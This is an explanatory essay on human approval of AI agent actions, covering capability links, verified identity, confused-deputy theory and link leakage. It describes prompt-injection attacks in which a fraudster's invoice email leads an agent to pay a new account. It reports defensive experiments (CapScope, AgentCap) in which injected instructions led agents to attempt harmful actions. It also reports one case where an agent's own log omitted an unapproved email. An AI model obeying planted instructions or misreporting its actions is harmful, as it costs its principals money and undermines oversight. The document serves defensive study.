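# Capability Links and Verified Identity for Approving Consequential AI Agent Actions

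## What is approved when a person approves an agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves the reader to act on it, an agent can send the email, change the customer record or pay the invoice itself. Most of what agents do is harmless or easy to undo, but for actions that are neither, many companies want a person, called the approver, to consent first.

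An approval can rest on possession or on identity. Under the possession model, software sends out a secret, usually inside a web link, and lets whoever presents it approve, as with a password-reset email. Under the identity model, software accepts the approval only from a particular person who has proved who they are, for instance by signing in, as bank customers do. Both models are much older than AI agents. With agents, though, software drafts the action that the person approves, and the request may come at an unexpected time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that an agent may reach a sensitive step hours or days after the user gave the instruction.

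### The path of a gated call

Agents act through tool calls, each of which is a request to one tool. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, a call contains the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values to use. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather lookup for New York. A payment would have the same format, perhaps a tool named `pay_supplier` with an amount, a payee and an account number. Nothing in the call marks the lookup as trivial or the payment as expensive, so somebody has to decide in advance which calls need a person's consent.

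The tool calls that need approval are consequential actions, meaning those whose effects are costly, hard to reverse or a burden on other people. Published lists of these actions overlap a good deal. *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, a guide from the workflow-automation software maker n8n, lists deleting data, sending external communications and making purchases. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* lists cancellations, edits and shell commands. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, includes committing code, deploying services and transferring funds. These lists sort actions by type, which is convenient for whoever configures the software but rather crude, since it puts a €12 purchase in the same category as a €48,000 one.

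Once a developer has marked a tool as needing approval, the process is much the same everywhere. In OpenAI's version, the model proposes the call, and the software running the agent records an interruption instead of executing it and saves the state of the run. The application then obtains a decision and resumes the same run from the saved state, either executing the tool or not. Since the application can store that state, the decision can come much later. n8n's version sends the request through one of nine channels, including Slack and Gmail, and shows the reviewer the tool and parameters the agent proposes to use. If the reviewer refuses, n8n cancels the call and informs the agent.

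The path leaves a lot open, including who decides. OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" may approve, and the sample program in its guide prints a line announcing that approval is required, then approves on the next line without asking anyone. This is obviously a placeholder for the developer to replace, but it shows that an approval, in the software, is a function call made by the application. Whether a finance director, an intern or an automatic rule is behind that call depends on what the developer builds.

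A refusal can also fail to stop an action. Elastic's *waitForApproval* describes an approval step in the company's workflow software that counts a decline as a successful completion. The workflow then continues to the next step unless its author has added a condition to stop it. Not responding is safer, because the step fails if no one responds within 24 hours or another limit the author sets.

The location of the approval check also matters, because a pause inside the agent's own program achieves little if the agent can reach the bank by another route. OpenAI warns that the checks it attaches to an agent's input run only for the first agent in a chain, and recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. South recommends a separate enforcement point, such as a gateway, that intercepts each request and refers it to a dedicated decision service.

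Standards do not settle much of this. The Model Context Protocol strongly recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the inputs. It does not prescribe how to ask, so an emailed link and a fingerprint scan are equally compatible with it.

### A payment of €48,000

For example, a company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. An email arrives with an invoice for €48,000 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent matches the invoice to an order and proposes a payment to the new account. The payment is routine unless a fraudster wrote the note, in which case the company may never recover the money. The company's software pauses the agent's tool call and requests approval. The company could have designed that request in any of three ways.

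In design A, the finance manager gets an email with an approval link. The link includes a bearer token, a secret string that works for anyone who presents it, so whoever opens the link can approve the payment.

In design B, the finance manager must sign in to the company's system and touch a hardware key, a small device that uses cryptography to prove that it is present.

Design C keeps the manager's sign-in and key from design B and adds a second employee, who must also approve before the money moves.

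A manager who presses "Approve" might mean that the invoice is correct, that the supplier is known, or merely that the agent should proceed. The software, however, runs one specific call with specific arguments, and one of those arguments is a bank account the company has never paid before. Whether the manager notices the new account depends partly on the approval message. In n8n, the person who builds the workflow writes that message and can insert the tool's name and parameters. If the builder includes the amount and the payee but forgets the account number, a manager who approves the request also approves the new account without seeing it. None of the three designs prevents this by itself.

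### Authentication, authorization and audit

Authentication establishes who someone is, authorization determines whether an action may happen, and an audit reconstructs what did happen. People often confuse the three, and keeping them separate matters more than usual with agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, puts them under separate headings in its request for advice from industry.

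Suppose the finance manager signs in, but company policy lets the manager release at most €25,000 to a new account. Authentication has succeeded, but authorization should fail for any larger payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that an agent may likewise hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In Design A, by contrast, the server checks the secret in the link and authorizes the payment without authenticating anybody at that moment. The company is relying on the email having reached the right inbox and stayed there.

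*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an audit record of an agent's action should connect the original request, the scope of the permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched and the time, along with any validation and escalation. Even a record with all these details can be poor evidence if the agent wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent's own log held three emails, while an independent gateway that carried the emails recorded four. The email missing from the agent's log was the one without a valid approval. Payment controls commonly separate the person who approves from the person who pays and record the approval independently of both, but the paper observes that agents often record their own approvals.

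According to South, when an agent acts on a user's behalf, the receiving service often logs the action exactly as if the user had done it. So a log entry reading "approved by finance manager" could mean that the manager read the request and consented, or that the agent's software used the manager's account. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorization in a way that nobody can later deny.

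### Standing access and single approvals

Agents get permission through standing access or single approvals. Standing access is whatever an agent can do at any time without asking. The invoice agent needs some standing access to read the mailbox, look up orders and prepare payments. A single approval covers one tool call and, if the software works properly, nothing after it.

An agent's standing access tends to be much wider than its task requires. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary. On an ordinary computer, the agent's process often also gets general abilities to read files, use the network and start other programs. An attacker who takes control of the agent, for example by planting instructions in a document it reads, can combine those abilities to do something the user never asked for.

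Surapani and colleagues conclude that software should decide on authority at each tool call rather than grant broad trust at the start. This seems right for automatic checks, since a program can check every call without getting tired, but it does not carry over to people. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will start approving by reflex. A finance manager who approves sixty stationery orders in a morning is badly prepared to judge a request about a new bank account. This is a reason to give agents standing access with tight limits for routine work, and to require a person's approval only for the few calls that deserve it.

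South also describes Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard suited to those few calls. The agent's software sends the request to a sign-in server, which contacts the user on their own device. The request can include a short message about the proposed action, and the agent can do other work while it waits.

The two kinds of permission are easy to confuse on a screen. A button reading "Approve this payment" approves one payment. Ticking a box beneath it that reads "Don't ask again for this supplier" grants standing access, which in the invoice example would go to whoever controls the new account.

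### Four tests

Four questions make it possible to compare designs A, B and C, and the many products that fall somewhere between them.

1. Who is able to approve? This means able in practice, whatever the policy document says. In design A it includes anyone who obtains the link.
2. What exactly does the approval cover? It might be one payment with a fixed amount and account, or "the pending payment", whose details could change between the click and the transfer.
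3. What does a thief gain by intercepting the request? A stolen email could hand over the power to approve, or only the knowledge that the company is about to pay someone €48,000.
4. What can the company show afterwards? It may be able to show that a certain person approved a certain payment, or only that somebody clicked.

A design can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, signing in with a hardware key gives strong evidence of who approved a payment, but very little evidence of what they approved unless the system ties the approval to the payment's details.

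### How current products ask

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for things, on November 13, 2026. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the user registers a card once. Before each purchase, the user must review what the agent is buying, what it costs and which card will be charged, and pass a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase, with its own security code and expiry date, only after the user has done both. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the security check on every purchase as one of the wallet's distinguishing features.

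This is close to design B, for consumers. Adding the card is standing set-up and permits no purchase by itself; each purchase needs a single approval from someone who can pass the check on the device. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the goal is for users to delegate more control to agents over time, which would shift purchases from single approvals towards standing access.

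n8n offers both models in one product, which makes the difference unusually easy to see. By default, n8n's *Approvals* explains, a request sent through Slack contains link buttons. n8n signs the links, so nobody can alter one to change what it does, but anyone who has the link can respond and n8n "can't tell who clicked". The output consists of the decision and the time. That is design A, with Slack in place of email.

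A newer option, still in preview, lets the workflow's builder list the permitted approvers. n8n verifies that the response came from Slack, checks the responder against the list, and adds the person's ID, name, username and usually email address to the output. If the builder leaves the list empty, every member of the channel can approve. Even with a list, this falls a little short of design B because the approver clicks once in Slack without proving their identity again. Anyone who found the approver's laptop unlocked with Slack open could approve the action.

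Elastic also sends one-click approval links to Slack, which people can use without signing in to Elastic's software. The company advises against these links for any workflow that is destructive, hard to reverse or likely to affect production systems. The worked example on the same page uses these links to approve cutting a computer off from the network.

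## What is a capability, and why might it suit agents?

An approval link is a simple kind of capability, which is an unforgeable reference that names a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. The idea comes from operating systems, where the holder was a running program and the thing was usually a file or a region of memory. Sixty years of work on capabilities can help decide how much authority to give an agent and what to send the person who approves its actions, though capabilities suit the agent much better than the approver.

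### Capabilities and access lists

Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). They needed to stop programs from interfering with each other on computers that ran programs for several users at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read (R) or read and write (RW). To use a segment, a program gives the position of the segment's entry in the list, such as "number 3". A program with no entry for a segment cannot refer to it.

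With an access control list, the system keeps a list with each file of the accounts that may use it. Any program can name any file, and when it does, the system checks whether the account the program is running under is on that file's list. Shared folders in an office usually work this way. A capability system doesn't need to check the account, because holding the capability is enough. In the invoice example, the emailed link in design A follows the capability model, and the sign-in in design B follows the access list model.

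### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells the "nearly true" story of an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file named STAT in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also contained BILL, the company's billing records.

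One customer learned of BILL and gave its name as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered SYSX, and opened the file. The compiler then wrote debugging text over the billing records.

No single step looks like a mistake. The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

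The obvious fixes have drawbacks. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some people might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs then needed more than two, and at one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

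With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it, while a customer with one could use it without any special rule. The fault disappears because whoever chooses the file must also supply the right to write to it.

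### The hostile invoice

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose it runs with the finance manager's full authority, and its payment tool accepts any account number. An outsider puts a new account number in the email, and the agent copies it into the call. The payment system approves the payment because the finance manager has the authority to make it.

An agent is also easier to fool than a compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including whatever a stranger wrote in an email. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends conventional software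 safeguards on what they can do. He also passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that has read a supplier's email could perhaps draft a payment, but not send it.

Common tools for building agents do not enforce anything of the kind unless the developer adds it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent can call, which the paper calls capability gating, using "capability" more loosely than Hardy does. By default, none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorized, so a well-formed account number goes through no matter who supplied it. In a simulated payment service, two cheaper models received a message that imitated a common type of invoice fraud,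 and each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. A program that compared the account with the operator's list of verified accounts blocked every attempt.

So a company can stop this attack without capabilities, by checking payments against a list of accounts. The capability version would give the agent a reference such as "pay this supplier's registered account, up to €50,000", and the tool would have no field for an account number. This is a little safer because it doesn't depend on a developer remembering to write the check. If the supplier really has changed banks, the agent cannot pay under either version, and a person has to decide. In the capability version, approving the change means creating a new capability for one payment to the new account. If the manager believes the fraudster's note and approves, the agent will hold a valid capability to pay the fraudster.

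### Attenuation and delegation

A capability's holder can delegate it by passing it on, or attenuate it by deriving a weaker one. Dennis and Van Horn's design allowed both. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in a history of capability computers, a program could start a subordinate program with an empty C-list, copy its own capabilities into that list with some or all of their rights, and remove them later.

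This fits agents well because a coordinating agent often hands parts of a large task to sub-agents. The coordinator of the invoice work might be able to pay registered suppliers up to €50,000, but it could limit a sub-agent to reading a single invoice. A hostile note in that invoice would then reach an agent that cannot make payments.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tried this with coding agents. Their system, CapScope, defines a capability as a type of action plus a condition on its arguments, such as writing to a file, provided the file is in the folder `src`. A capability is a valid attenuation of another if it has the same action and every argument that meets its condition also meets the other's. Permission to write to one file in `src` is therefore a valid attenuation of the example, but permission to write anywhere in the project is not. CapScope fixes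 the maximum authority for the whole task before any agent reads the project's files, using only the user's request and the file names. Each sub-agent then gets part of that maximum, and the software keeps the record where the model cannot read or change it.

The experiment used five small repairs to Python programs. One agent coordinated, a second ran the tests, a third edited the code and a fourth ran the tests again. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in one of five places, such as a README file or the output of a test, and did 75 runs under each security arrangement. The harmful action occurred in 47 runs with no restrictions, 33 with a policy that fitted the task but applied to all the agents alike, and 3 with CapScope. The agents completed 72 of the 75 repairs without restrictions and 68 with CapScope.

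Under CapScope, agents were still fooled into attempting the harmful action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the agent that tried nearly always lacked permission for it. Bouras and colleagues trace the attacks that succeeded to permissions wider than the job required, or to planted text that influenced the coordinator while it was choosing what to grant. The average run also took more than twice as long, partly because blocked agents kept trying.

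The experiment was small and used one model. As Bouras and colleagues point out, it also did not quite test Hardy's solution, because the model still names files as text and the software looks up each request in a table for that agent. The result supports giving each agent narrow authority more than it supports any particular way of representing that authority. CapScope can also ask the user to approve a call outside an agent's permissions, but the researchers switched this feature off for the experiment. The software records the approval as a new capability, and the model cannot approve its own request.

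### Three objections

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) answers three long-standing objections: that capabilities are just access lists in another form, that nobody can stop them from spreading, and that nobody can revoke them.

Miller and colleagues dispute the claim that access lists and C-lists are equivalent. The claim is based on a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, in which each cell records what that user may do with that file. An access list is a column and a C-list is a row, so both kinds of list hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows permissions at one moment and leaves out how programs refer to things and how permissions change. Under access lists, a program refers to a file by a name that carries no permission, and Hardy's compiler shows what can happen when the name comes from one party and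 the permission from another. Access lists also need a name for every user, so in practice they assign permissions to whole accounts, while capability systems can treat every running program separately.

The argument about names is sound and applies to every access list. The argument about accounts was based on the systems of the time and is weaker now. CapScope, for example, keeps a separate permission table for each sub-agent, however short-lived, without using object references.

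The worry that capabilities will spread, known as the confinement problem, goes back to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. Boebert imagined a system with two levels of secrecy. Alice works at the low level and has a capability to write to a low-level file. Bob works at the high level and can read files at both levels. The rules forbid Bob to write at the low level because he could leak secrets that way. But Alice can write her capability into the low-level file, and Bob can read it and use it to write at the low level.

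Miller and colleagues answer that this attack works only if capabilities are ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems separate capabilities from data, so permission to read a file's data does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. In the systems they defend, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already holds one for reaching Bob. An administrator can therefore seal off a group of programs by giving them no connection to the outside. A formal proof from 2000 supports this answer. But Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert is right about any system that cannot tell capabilities from data.

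They admit that nobody can remove a capability from its holder, but they offer a way to revoke the access it gives. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, where all three are programs. Alice creates a small forwarding program that relays messages to Carol, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps the power to switch it off. Once she does, Bob still has his capability, but neither it nor any copy he passed on can be used to reach Carol. The method dates from 1974 and plainly works, but Alice has to set it up in advance. If she gave Bob direct access to begin with, she has no forwarder to switch off.

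Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes in a mailing-list thread also called *Capability Myths Demolished*, thinks the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each complaint with an extension to the model. The forwarder does not seem to be such an extension, since it is an ordinary program using ordinary capabilities. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities considered only the arrangement of permissions, an approach that would miss what a forwarder does. Leichter's criticism is stronger on confinement, where the paper's answer depends on the system separating capabilities from data. Not every system does this, and email certainly does not.

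### Object capabilities and secret links

Miller and colleagues defend object capabilities, which the operating system or programming language protects. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a program could print "number 3" in a message without sharing its access, because number 3 on the reader's own list points to something else. The Chicago Magic Number Machine, which a university group began in 1967 and never completed, used hardware for the same purpose. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, capabilities had their own registers and memory segments, and ordinary programs could not operate on them as data.

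A link has no such protection. Its bearer token is plain text, so it can leak anywhere text can, such as through a forwarded email or a server log. Guessing is a much smaller danger. *Mashing with permission* (2008), which proposes secret links as a general way to control access on the web, calculates the odds for a random secret of 64 bits, or 13 characters. If a server has issued a million links and can answer a thousand requests a second, an attacker using all of that capacity would need 292 years for an even chance of guessing one.

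Most of the case for object capabilities nevertheless survives the move to links.

| Argument for object capabilities | Does it hold for an approval link? |
|---|---|
| Whoever names the thing also supplies the right to use it | Yes, if the link stands for one fixed action |
| A holder can obtain a weaker version to pass on | Yes, if the server is willing to issue one |
| The issuer can cut off access | Yes, because every use goes through the server, which can cancel the secret |
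| The system needs no list of users | Yes |
| The system can control who receives a capability | No, because anyone can copy the text and send it to anyone |

Capability links have an advantage over a plain sign-in because they join the name of a resource to the right to use it. *Mashing with permission* describes a user who has signed in to a web-mail service and then visits a malicious page. A script on the page automatically submits a form telling the mail service to forward the user's email to the attacker. The browser attaches the user's sign-in, as it does to any request to that service, and the service starts forwarding. The browser is the confused deputy. Without a defence, a manager signed in to a payment system could approve a payment this way without seeing it. A popular defence puts an unguessable secret into each genuine form, which in effect adds a small capability to the sign-in.

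Losing control over who receives the capability is harder to remedy. In *Object Capabilities and Their Benefits for Web Application Security*, Koppmann built a prototype that used links as access tokens and judged the approach workable with existing browsers. He also found that browsers can transmit data either secretly or in a shareable form, but not both.

### The www-tag debate

In 2014 the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, published draft advice on secret links, which it called capability URLs. The draft advised against making them the default choice, and an argument followed on www-tag, the mailing list of the consortium's architecture group. Van Kesteren (2014) warned that such links "leak like crazy" unless developers are careful, because a page that loads a common piece of code from Google could reveal its address to Google. Kemp (2014) replied that the same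 might be said about passwords.

Meijer (2014) went further, arguing that capability URLs should be the default. The main argument was attenuation, meaning that a user can give a program a link to one folder instead of a login to the whole account. Meijer also questioned the draft's advice that links should expire, because making a user sign in again to renew a link that permits very little may expose a far more valuable login.

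Mendelsohn (2014) doubted that the web could keep addresses secret, because nobody had designed it to. Mendelsohn feared that encouraging these links would lead to demands that browsers, proxies and logging software start protecting them. Mendelsohn contrasted the web with Unix, where only the operating system can open a file and create its handle, whereas URLs are strings that appear in clear text in server logs. Meijer (2014) answered these comments point by point, but accepted that a system of secret strings is "significantly less secure" than one of object capabilities. One precaution, which *Mashing with permission* also recommends, is to put the secret after a # sign, in a part of the address that browsers do not send to servers. Meijer thought developers could fix the faults of links with such precautions, but could not fix the faults of many of the alternatives.

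Rees (2014) recalled that the group had reached a stalemate on much the same questions in 2009 and 2010. Rees considered it too late to discourage a practice that people already found easier than accounts and passwords, but thought that explaining the risks might still help. The two main opponents ended up fairly close. Mendelsohn had never objected to unguessable links as such. Meijer, in a last message quoted by Rees (2015), still favoured them as the default but asked that the draft not weigh the two approaches at all.

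Meijer's argument is strong where people want to share access. An approval is different because the finance manager can sign in personally and does not need to give anyone a password. A company that has chosen a particular person to decide also does not want the decision to be easy to pass on, but easy sharing is the main attraction of a link. Mendelsohn's doubt therefore matters more in design A than it would for a shared document. Agents are closer to the case Meijer had in mind because they constantly hand work to one another, and the software around them can keep their permissions out of the text that the model handles.

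### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities to every tool call an agent makes. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which is conventional software, checks the request against the developer's rules and issues a signed capability token if the request passes. A separate gateway inspects the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

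The token has an identifier and names the agent, the action, the resource, the declared purpose and the session. It also states when it was issued, when it expires, how many calls it allows and the agent's trust score, which falls when the engine refuses a request. The remaining fields list the capabilities the agent must already hold and the combinations it may not hold, and include the audit record of the decision to issue the token. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

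An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session if the developer's rules permit it. The new token must cover the same action and resource, and it cannot allow more calls or expire later than the original. Each delegation also reduces the number of further delegations allowed, so every chain eventually ends.

The signature on AgentCap's token prevents forgery, but the token is a string and can still be copied. The gateway therefore also checks which agent is presenting it. Another agent that obtains the token cannot use it, provided the gateway can tell the agents apart. Using the token requires both possession and the right identity, so it is not a bearer token. *DelegateGuard* (2026), another design for agents that delegate work, also adds the holder's identity to each capability.

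Narrow tokens would not be enough if a hostile document could still determine the payee. In AgentCap, the developer marks certain arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and certain sources as untrusted, such as retrieved text. The engine rejects a value for a sensitive argument if that value appears only in untrusted sources. CaMeL, an earlier system described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), similarly records where each value came from and who may read it. With the right markings, AgentCap would block payment to the new account in the invoice example. It would also block the payment if the supplier really had written the note, so somebody would have to confirm the account in another way.

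Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao evaluated the system on two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). They ran each with two OpenAI models and also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents could no longer complete.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
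| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still succeeded only required the agent to write something, which a gate on tools cannot prevent. The others exploited gaps in the rules, where the researchers had left an argument unprotected or a source unmarked. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, although they froze the rules before testing. A company that cannot foresee its users' tasks as well would probably leave more gaps or block more legitimate work.

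The trust score could also make the system rather strict. Under the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8, and one refusal lowers its score to 0.56. The banking example requires a score of 0.8 to send money, and by the paper's formula the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to return to that level.

AgentCap's token has fields for an agent and a purpose, but the model supplies the purpose and no field identifies a person. The system would have to require the finance manager's consent elsewhere, perhaps as a condition for issuing the payment token. If the manager gave that consent through an emailed link, anyone who obtained the link could satisfy the condition, however carefully the gateway checked the agent.

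## How do approval links reach the wrong hands?

Password-reset links are the best-studied links similar to approval links. PortSwigger's *Password reset poisoning*, a guide from a web-security company, describes the usual process. A user enters an email address, and the website generates a temporary random token, stores it with the user's account and emails a link containing it. When someone opens the link, the website looks up the token's account and lets that person choose a new password. It then destroys the token.

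Approval links are in some ways harder to protect than password reset links. A user who asks for a reset is waiting for the email and will probably open it within minutes, whereas an agent may ask for approval while the finance manager is asleep. The owner of a hijacked account also tends to notice, because the old password stops working. If someone else opens the manager's approval link, the company may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money.

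### Guessable tokens

An attacker who guesses a token can use the approval link without intercepting the email. The average number of guesses needed to find a working link is the number of possible tokens divided by the number of links that currently work. The waiting times below assume a server that answers 1,000 guesses a second.

| Token | Possible tokens | Average wait with 1 million live links | Average wait with 100 live links |
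|---|---|---|---|
| Six letters or digits, ignoring case | 2.2 billion | 2 seconds | 6 hours |
| Six letters or digits, case-sensitive | 57 billion | 57 seconds | 6.6 days |
| 64 random bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 600 years | About 6 million years |
| 120 random bits | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years | 4 × 10²³ years |

The shortest wait in the last row is about three billion times the age of the universe, so nobody will guess a 120-bit token. The number of live links also matters. An attacker who guesses at random cannot choose whose link they find, so one company with a hundred pending approvals is a much less attractive target than a service that handles approvals for thousands of companies.

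Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, a World Wide Web Consortium finding on secret links, recommends at least 120 random bits. Hoffman-Andrews (2014), an engineer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who commented on the draft, suggested that servers also limit the rate of requests. A limit of one guess a second would increase the 57 seconds in the table to about 16 hours, which is still not enough to make a six-character token secure.

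Short tokens are common in text messages, where long addresses are awkward. For *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), Danish, Acharya and colleagues collected 33 million messages from 25 public gateways, which are websites that lend out phone numbers and show the incoming messages to anyone. The messages contained 322,949 different links, which the researchers opened at least a year after the messages arrived. A language model flagged pages that seemed to contain personal information, and the researchers checked the flagged pages by hand. They confirmed that 701 links, from 177 services, revealed private data to anyone who had the link.

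The researchers estimated that 125 of those services used tokens with fewer than 64 bits, based on each token's length and the kinds of characters in it. They then altered tokens by hand, making at most ten attempts each, and reached another customer's data at 13 services. A car-transport company had put its order numbers in the links, so the next number opened the next customer's quote. At EverQuote, an insurance marketplace that has since fixed the fault, the tokens had five letters, and the third attempt opened a stranger's quote. Five letters allow at most 380 million combinations, and the company reports handling 35 million quote requests.

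The figure of 13 is a minimum, because ten attempts can succeed only where live tokens follow a pattern or lie very close together. The figure of 125 could be wrong in either direction. A 60-bit token falls below the threshold, but an attacker facing a million live links would still need 37 years on average to guess one. A long token passes the test even if the server generates tokens by counting upwards.

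The sample is also limited, because people who use public gateways are not typical customers, and by waiting a year the researchers left out nearly every link with a sensible expiry date. The study therefore shows that many companies have the fault, including 19 in finance, but not how common it is among companies that send links.

At 20 of the 177 services, the link let a visitor do more than read. Fourteen let the visitor change someone's personal data, five gave access to the person's account, and one, the job site iHire, did both. At iHire, a visitor could change the account's email address and password without signing in. These cases are the most like an approval link, because having the link is enough to act.

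### Poisoned links and relayed codes

A strong token doesn't help if the link containing it leads to the wrong place. Some websites build the link in a password reset email from information in the incoming request, which the requester can falsify. PortSwigger calls the resulting attack password reset poisoning. The victim receives a genuine email with a valid token, but the link leads to the attacker's server, and opening it gives the attacker the token. The attacker also gets the token if an antivirus scanner opens the link, even if the victim never does.

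The remedy is to take the website's address from a fixed setting and ignore any address in the request. Software that sends approval links needs the same precaution, perhaps more so, because an agent supplies much of the request and may have copied part of it from a stranger's email.

Links do have an advantage over the short codes that many services send instead. Gelernter and colleagues (2017), in *The password reset MitM attack*, showed that a malicious website could start a password reset at another company and then ask for that company's code as if it were part of its own sign-up. In their experiments with Facebook accounts, most participants typed in the code without noticing the attack. Many copied the code from the notification on their phone without reading the message.

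When the researchers sent a link that opened a page warning of an attempted password reset, every participant detected the attack. People naturally open a link rather than copy it into another website, so the company controls what they see. Unlike a six-digit code, an approval link could similarly open a page showing the amount and the new bank account.

### The value of a mailbox

An attacker who can read the manager's email can see every approval link sent there. *Email as a Master Key*, a study by Li, Wang and Sun presented at the INFOCOM conference in 2018, measured how often access to a user's email also gives access to their other accounts. Of the 500 most visited websites, the researchers examined the 239 where they could create an account and the site offered a way to recover it. At 213 of these (89.1%), access to the user's email was enough to reset the password.

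A new password does not always get an attacker in, so Li and colleagues excluded 12 sites where the attacker could not learn the username from the mailbox and 7 that detected unusual logins. They tested for this detection by signing in from what looked like a different country and computer. This left 194 of the 239 sites (81.1%) open to anyone with access to the mailbox. Thirty-five of the 239 offered a second login step, but all left it off by default, so the researchers did not count it as protection.

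None of the six financial sites accepted email alone for resetting a forgotten password. The sample is small, partly because most banks let only existing customers register online, and the sites may well have changed since 2018. Still, a company that releases €48,000 through an emailed link relies on a method that none of those sites accepted for password resets. Requiring a sign-in does not fully solve the problem, because account recovery is often the weak point of identity systems too.

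Li and colleagues proposed that websites mark their recovery emails, and that mail providers withhold the contents until the user passes a second check, such as a code sent by text message. Hoffman-Andrews had similarly suggested that providers hold back all secret links for a week if a mailbox showed signs of a takeover, while the owner regained control. Both ideas require websites and mail providers to agree on how to mark the messages, and a week's delay would be too long for many approvals.

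### Browsers, logs and public archives

Opening a link creates more copies of it. Besides the server logs that Mendelsohn mentioned, Tennison lists the browser's history, which a hosted service may synchronise to other devices. Some browsers also send addresses to their makers to check for phishing. If the page includes an image or a script from another company, the browser may send that company the page's address in the request's Referer header.

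Developers can close some of these routes. Hoffman-Andrews recommended a setting that limits the Referer header to the name of the site, and a page can replace the secret address in the browser's address bar with an ordinary one. Putting the secret after a # sign keeps it out of the header, but Tennison warns that scripts from other companies can still read the full address. An approval page should therefore load nothing from outside, including common visitor-counting scripts.

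Security tools can make a private link public. Mail providers and company security gateways often forward suspicious links to scanning services such as urlscan.io and VirusTotal, which may publish their reports so that others can look up the same address. For *The Silent Spill* (2026), Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues collected 6,094,475 addresses between January and April 2025 from three such services, the Wayback Machine and a group of text-sharing sites. Their software kept addresses that contained telltale words such as "token" or "invoice", or that were unusually long or complex. It then loaded those that still worked and flagged 12,331 potential leaks. The researchers checked 232 of these by hand and judged 28 to be false alarms.

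The leaks included 26 live password-reset links and 12 open sessions on e-signature platforms, some of them for order contracts and job offers. The e-signature sessions are effectively approval links, because they are meant to record a particular person's consent. Anyone who found one could view or alter the contract.

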